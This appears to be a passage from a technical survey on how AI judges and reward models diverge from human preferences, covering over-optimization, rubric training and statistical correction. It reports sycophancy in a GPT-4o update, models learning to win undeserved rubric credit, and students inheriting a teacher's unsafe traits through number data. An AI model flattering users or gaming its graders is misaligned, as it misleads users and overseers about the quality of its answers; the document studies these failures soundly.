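A bias toward long replies is hard to measure because a longer reply may also be more complete. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, for instance by padding a plain answer about exercise, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Both responses in each pair were rewrites, so any traces of rewriting would appear in both.

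The researchers tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority choice counted as the human verdict. The researchers compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

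A strong preference isn't necessarily an error, since people may share it. The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Models and people can also have similar overall preferences but disagree on individual pairs. They chose flattering replies at similar rates, but often in different cases, so they disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs.

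The reward models probably learned some of these preferences from human choices. In a sample of their training data, people chose the response with lists 65.5% of the time when only one response had them, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. In the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples in which the exaggerated response lost, disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. This suggests that the training data was partly responsible.

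The figures are uncertain because each feature had only 100 human verdicts. The method also counts a tie between the human raters as a vote against the exaggerated version, so a model that slightly preferred that version would count as disagreeing with people who saw no difference.

Position bias is easier to measure, by showing the judge each pair in both orders. When a developer shuffles the order, position bias mostly adds noise to training, because no kind of reply consistently benefits. It does more harm in an evaluation that always shows the new model's reply first.

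Some judges also favor their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, looked for cases in which a model rated its own summaries above others that people considered equally good, to separate this bias from a real difference in quality. They also fine-tuned models to recognize their own text. A model's preference for its own text grew as it became better at recognizing that text.

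An AI judge can also favor models related to it. If a model writes the training data for a student and later judges the student's answers, it may reward traces of its own style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in a paper of that name, and they detect it by checking whether a student does better under a related judge than under an unrelated one. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 48% when another company's model is. Leakage might explain some of the difference. Sharma and colleagues' experiment had this risk because GPT-4 both supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

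Unrelated models can share errors too. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. They found that AI judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

This makes it risky to use one AI judge to check another. If two judges each get 20 pairs in 100 wrong and their errors are independent, the second will correctly judge about 16 of the 20 pairs that the first gets wrong. If they make the same errors, the second will get all 20 wrong too.

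### How training turns a slight preference into a habit

If a judge scores a flattering reply 0.2 points higher than an equally good plain one, it will choose the flattering reply 55% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who checked a few dozen pairs could easily miss a preference this small.

Reinforcement learning can make it much larger. When the developer also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, the ideal result of training is

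$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{b\,r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the score, and $b$ measures how hard training pushes toward higher scores. A weaker penalty means a larger $b$. An extra 0.2 points multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by $e^{0.2b}$.

If 10% of the starting model's replies are flattering, the share rises to 45% when $b$ is 10, 86% when $b$ is 20, and more than 99.9% when $b$ is 50, even though the judge prefers flattering replies by only 55 to 45 in every case. In practice, flattering replies would differ from plain ones in other ways that affect the score, and training would usually stop before reaching this theoretical result.

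### When a higher score means a worse reply

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimize for an imperfect score before quality starts to fall. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. This model chose between the two responses in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these choices, then optimized against the smaller models' scores while tracking the large model's scores.

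The simplest way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As $n$ grows, the chosen responses look less and less like the model's ordinary output, so the KL divergence between the two rises. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary responses that score lower than a given response. Choosing the best of $n$ makes that response $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen responses gives

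$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues defined the distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found that true quality followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset the gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The table shows an example with invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

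| Distance $d$ | Responses to choose from | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 0 |

A developer who goes from 147 responses to 22,000 generates about 150 times as much text but gets responses no better than with six. The developer couldn't detect this from the reward model's scores, because they keep rising. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

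Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement. A given KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true quality at a given distance. It acted much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

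Ordinary noise can't explain why quality eventually falls. Suppose a reward model's score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The expected quality of a response with score $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

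If quality and noise vary equally, a response that scores 3 points above average can be expected to be 1.5 points above average in quality. A higher score would still mean a better response on average. In the experiments, however, higher scores eventually meant worse responses. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had a different form, or that the reward models had some other kind of flaw. A systematic bias would have this effect, such as a preference for padding, which does little harm in small amounts but a lot in large ones.

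More comparisons and larger reward models both improved true quality, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Larger assistants gained less from the same reward model, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods such as DPO, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training changed the results but didn't prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse. Removing one known bias is evidently not enough if the training signal has other flaws.

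Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as random draws whose quality follows a normal distribution. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, so it can't identify a response better than the best of those. With a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain in quality is no more than

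$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a particular prompt. The limit applies even if every label is correct.

The limit rises very slowly as data grows. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 41%. The formula also implies that training should stop at a KL divergence that grows roughly in line with $\log M$. Stopping earlier leaves some improvement unused, and stopping later risks over-optimization.

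Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its choices, and used each to pick from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, $\log M$ for 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ for 80.3% and $M$ for 57.1%. Peak quality therefore clearly grows very slowly with $M$, but these results hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the two larger models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better.

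Both studies treated a reward model's scores as the true quality. If that model and the smaller ones all scored answers higher for lists or padding, adding these would have counted as an improvement. Human-judged quality could therefore peak earlier than these curves suggest. Aouad and colleagues name testing their rule on human preferences as a next step.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

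OpenAI uses several reward signals, and the balance among them shapes the model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies, along with fresher data and changes to memory. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further.

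A thumbs-up records a user's reaction right after reading a reply. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may welcome encouragement but regret quitting a month later. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users who had the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

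Some expert testers, however, reported that the model felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test couldn't have been an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on a test that measures it, whether or not its advice is good.

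OpenAI attributes the bias in this case partly to user ratings, and doesn't specify whether AI judges contributed to the other reward signals. The people who noticed something wrong were experts who had spent time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Replacing the users with AI judges wouldn't obviously have helped, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose flattering replies much more often than people did.

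### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a habit that *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces to a particular reward. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%.

The habit was most common in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

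OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward that encouraged the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to responses with these words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as training increased the use of the words under those instructions, their use without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion.

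Training on the model's own output probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favors playful replies, some of those replies mention goblins, and the model writes more like them. When developers use these replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, later models learn the habit without receiving the original reward. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Selection by a reward made a rare word common here, whereas in model collapse rare material disappears from the output.

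The comparison of rewards is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward encouraged the habit. The evidence for the full loop is weaker, because OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward or the reused examples. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

A judge that reads replies one at a time would have trouble noticing such a habit. OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. The problem is apparent only across many replies, so training on accurate scores for each reply can still produce an annoying model.

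### Do models all give the same answers?

A judge also cannot detect a loss of variety from a single reply. If an assistant compares time to a river, the judge may reasonably give the metaphor a high score without knowing that the last fifty replies used it too.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied how much language models' answers vary. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, 50 times per request. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar they were. A score close to 1 indicates that two answers have nearly the same meaning.

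Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers on the same subject have more in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These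 pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

Some unusual similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of answer pairs had similarity scores above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, roughly two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute how *Artificial Hivemind* describes its best-known example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of those answers, from 43 models, and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Many other comparisons appeared occasionally. This corrects the description, but the answers still vary little, since about nine in ten mention a river.

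People might choose the river just as often, since the comparison is ancient. Neither study has suitable human answers to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Rewording the request can help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and many more answers were hard to classify. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

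Jiang and colleagues also examined how well AI judges and reward models rate such answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs. The models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people considered the answers similar in quality or disagreed with one another.

Part of that decline is a statistical effect, because correlation falls when the answers being judged become more alike, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose true quality and a judge's random errors each have a variance of 1. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is then 0.71. If a researcher keeps only answers of similar quality, so that the variance of quality falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.45.

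The result still matters for training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. If people like two metaphors equally but a reward model gives one a slightly higher score, training will make that metaphor more common, and with enough optimization the other may disappear.

Human raters may also prefer typical wording. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared responses that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators tended to rate a response as more helpful if a pretrained model assigned it a higher probability.

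The formula for idealized reinforcement learning shows how this preference would reduce variety. Suppose the score adds $a \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ to the true quality, so that more typical responses get a small bonus. For responses of equal quality, training then gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1+ab}$$

If a model initially compares time to a river in 60% of cases and to a thief in 40%, an $ab$ of 1 raises the river's share to 69%, and an $ab$ of 5 raises it to 92%, even if nobody dislikes the thief comparison.

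This mechanism is plausible, but *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't test it. Jiang and colleagues show that models often give similar answers, but not how much of the similarity comes from rewards. They leave the cause open and mention shared training data and contamination from synthetic data among the possible causes.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for tigers, and had it write examples containing only numbers. They filtered out explicit mentions of the trait, trained students on different amounts of the data, and then asked the students about animals.

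Some change could come from training on numbers at all, so the researchers also trained matching students on numbers from a teacher without the trait. For a trait $\tau$ and $n$ examples, they measured

$$\Delta_\tau(n) = s_\tau(\text{student of the tiger teacher}) - s_\tau(\text{student of the ordinary teacher})$$

where $s_\tau$ is how strongly a student expresses the trait, here a preference for tigers. They calculated the same difference for other animals to see whether the student had acquired the teacher's exact preference or only a related one.

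With little data, the student often acquired a preference related to the teacher's, so a teacher that liked tigers could produce a student that liked lions. In tests of 16 animals, the student's preference increased most for the intended animal in only 2 cases with 1,000 examples, but in 14 cases with 40,000. For plants, the number rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 with 100,000.

When Dong and colleagues fixed the total number of training examples at 60,000 and varied how many were different, the effect grew with the number of different examples, so repeating the same ones was not enough. One possible reason is that each set of numbers contains only a faint trace of the teacher's preference, which becomes clearer as the student trains on more independent examples, much as averaging removes noise.

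The trait can also be harmful. In another experiment, the researchers instructed the teacher to be evil and again trained students on restricted data. AI judges and people then assessed the students' answers to 300 prompts designed to test safety.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, according to AI judges | Unsafe answers, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Evil teacher, 10,000 examples | 10.7% | 11.7% |
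| Evil teacher, 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| Evil teacher, 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked for a quick way to make money, the student of the ordinary teacher suggested selling unused items online, while the student trained on 40,000 examples suggested online scams. At every size, the AI judges rated slightly fewer answers unsafe than people did, but their ratings showed the same trend.

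These experiments gave the teachers strong traits on purpose, and many used the same model as teacher and student. Traits transferred less consistently between models from different families, though some transfer still occurred. The results don't show how often ordinary distillation passes an unwanted trait from teacher to student.

They do show a weakness in a common way of checking synthetic data. If a developer trains a student model on a small sample, sees nothing wrong and then generates fifty times as much data, they may miss a trait that appears only with the larger set. Reading the examples wouldn't reveal the trait, because a list of numbers looks the same to a person whether or not the model that generated it prefers tigers.

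## What makes AI judges more faithful to human judgment?

AI judges match people better when they have specific criteria to apply or have learned from the people whose judgment they are supposed to predict. Long training can still exploit the remaining errors, and developers need some human labels to measure those errors.

### How rubric training works

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

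One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction is risky. Suppose response A calculates the full requirement and recommends giving all of it, while response B recommends the safe dose and explains why, but shows no calculation.

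| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Half met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
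| Calls the acidosis severe and in need of caution | 0.3 | Half met | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The score is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 5.3. A strict judge gives response A 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and response B 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A lenient judge that accepts half-met criteria gives response A 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, so the unsafe answer wins.

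In the experiment, the model wrote 16 responses to each question and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more likely. If a group contained A, B and two other responses with scores of 0.80 and 0.20, A would get −0.59 and B +0.17 under the strict judge. Under the lenient judge, A would be slightly positive and B slightly negative, so training would push the model toward A's unsafe dose.

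Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked best, perhaps because adding up the rubric's items with fixed weights can't account for how recommending an unsafe dose spoils an otherwise good answer.

### How much rubrics help

Models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, than models trained on a judge's overall score without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, they scored up to 7% higher. Both figures are relative improvements, not percentage points. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the model may have gained partly by learning that judge's habits. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

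A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts, helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
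| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Adding either the rubric or the reference answer raised the score by about eight points, and adding both raised it by 12. Much of a good rubric's value can therefore come from the expert knowledge behind it. Given that knowledge, a model wrote rubrics about as useful as human-written ones. The importance labels seem to matter less, since removing them in another test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

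*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for everyday requests. Models write several answers of varying quality to a request, and another model writes a checklist of ways an answer could fail, weighting each item from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then scores two new responses on every item. If a program can check an item, such as whether a keyword appears, the method averages the program's result with the judge's score. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a DPO training pair.

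Training with an AI judge that used checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks in the study. On FollowBench, the share of requests where the model met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 70.3%. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

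A conventional reward model did better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. The model trained with it won 44.8% of comparisons, while the model trained with checklists won 36.2%. But training with that reward model lowered scores on FollowBench. Checklists seem most useful when a request spells out what the user wants, and less useful when the choice is mainly a matter of taste.

Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which verifiable rewards for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone.

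### Meeting the criteria without writing a better answer

AI judges commonly err by accepting half-met criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

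With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, as the model increasingly learned to get undeserved credit. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, 36% involved a response that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but less precise point. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion like "shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose" into two would give the judge one less chance to credit a response that meets only part of it.

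A more accurate judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, only AI judges that used the rubrics preferred its answers, while those without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, much like the first rubrics for academic papers. No people compared the answers, but AI judges usually favor longer replies, so that bias is unlikely to explain why the judges without rubrics preferred the original model's more concise answers.

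Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed over-optimization during rubric training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per token, graded the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

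If one judge were always harsher by the same amount, its curve would be lower but would still rise with the other, so over-optimization is a better explanation than a fixed difference in strictness. Claude's own errors could still have grown as the answers changed.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. They used the same remaining criteria for every response to a prompt, so the scores were comparable. A stock phrase or tidy summary therefore no longer earned credit every time. Over the last 200 steps, ignoring about half the criteria raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

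The highest scores reached during training changed much less, from 31.2% to 31.5% and from 67.5% to 69.8%. Dropout therefore mainly protects a developer who trains for too long. It works less well when a rubric's criteria overlap. If three criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together further improved the results.

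Other proposals change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a way to revise and reweight criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable the same answers are without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. When it stops shrinking, further training probably isn't helping. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, but a model that had fully learned a bad rubric would also do well on it.

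### Reasoning, fine-tuning and panels

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces noise but leaves its biases in place. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when sampled with some randomness. The checklist method averages 25 scores per item to reduce this variation. Averaging only five took 55% less time and worked about as well on two benchmarks, but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench, where some constraints are hard to judge.

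Reasoning before a verdict can reduce bias if the judge would otherwise rely on a superficial cue such as length. But the evidence is mixed, since only one of three reasoning reward models clearly outperformed ordinary ones in the earlier test of creative writing. Reasoning also can't supply facts the judge doesn't have. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks. For the museum exhibit, such a judge might search a catalog for each artifact, which would catch made-up artifacts that a judge reasoning from memory could miss.

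Fine-tuning on human preferences reduces bias more directly, because the judge learns what a particular group of people values. But like the reward model trained on professional writers' edits, the judge may predict other groups' preferences badly.

Some fine-tuned judges learn from another model's judgments instead of people's. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained its judges on 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, which cost about $4,000. A judge trained this way can become more consistent, but it has no human labels from which to learn where GPT-4 is wrong.

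Removing a known bias by formula also requires knowing what people want. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, correcting for length improved the choice of best responses on a dataset where people didn't share the judge's preference for length. The same correction made the choices worse on a set of news summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher scores.

A panel of different models reduces noise and any biases its members don't share, but not their shared mistakes. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other on similar tasks. But strong judges reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric, and adding more judges with the same rubric wouldn't have revealed this.

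### Learning from written feedback

An expert's explanation of a verdict gives an AI judge more to learn from than a score alone. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a way to use such explanations when an expert can assess only a small share of a model's output.

The method starts with a weak judge based on the same model that is being trained. The model trains on this judge's scores for a while, and then the expert writes detailed assessments of some of the model's latest answers. The researchers use these assessments to update the judge, by changing its instructions or fine-tuning it, and continue training the model. Each round corrects the judge on the kinds of answers the model is now writing, including those that exploit the judge's errors.

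No human expert took part. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert for Qwen3-8B, which wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Ye and Benton measured success as

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{expert}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

where each $S$ is an average score from the expert. $S_{\text{start}}$ is the score before training, and $S_{\text{expert}}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's own scores for around 100,000 answers. That training raised the stories' score by 39 points out of 100 and the plans' by 18.

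| How the weak judge learned | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No updates, training stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| New rubrics based on the expert's assessments | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

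New rubrics helped with stories but not with plans, perhaps because Haiku was already a fairly good judge of plans. Performance hardly improved after the first rubric update in either case. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better, but it required the expert's written explanations. When the judge learned only from scores, the model began to over-optimize within 200 steps of every update. Training the judge on the written feedback alone worked as well as training it on both. A judge that sees only scores may learn a superficial pattern, because a score of 60 doesn't show whether the plot or the dialogue was weak.

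A human expert would still have a lot to read. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 in each round. At ten minutes per story, the first batch would take 500 hours.

People may also be harder to learn from than Opus. Opus's scores for the same story typically varied by only four or five points, while several human experts might disagree about what makes a story good. The results show that a weak model can learn much of a stronger model's judgment, but they don't show whether people would prefer the resulting stories. That is uncertain, especially since many AI judges prefer AI prose to that of skilled writers. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

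### Correcting AI scores with a small human sample

For evaluation, developers often need only an average, such as the share of an assistant's replies that people would find acceptable. They can have an AI judge score many replies, have people label a small random sample, and use the replies judged by both to correct the AI scores.

Suppose people accept 74% of 1,000 randomly chosen replies. The AI judge accepts 81% of the same 1,000, and 80% of 100,000 others. The judge is too lenient by about seven points, but this affects both of its averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of one point suggests that the 1,000 replies happened to be slightly better than the rest, so the human figure should come down a little. The corrected estimate is

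$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{rest}} - \bar a_{\text{labeled}})$$

where $\bar h$ is the human average, the two $\bar a$ values are the AI judge's averages, and $\lambda$ sets how much to rely on the judge. With $n$ human labels and a practically unlimited number of AI scores, the variance of this estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_h^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_a + \lambda^2\sigma_a^2}{n}$$

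where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of the human and AI scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_h/\sigma_a$, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.7, the variance falls to 51% of its original value, so 1,000 human labels give about the same precision as 1,960 normally would. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.77, the estimate is 73.2%, and the margin of error shrinks from about 2.7 points to 1.9. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 labels would be equivalent to only 1,333, and with 0.9, to about 5,260.

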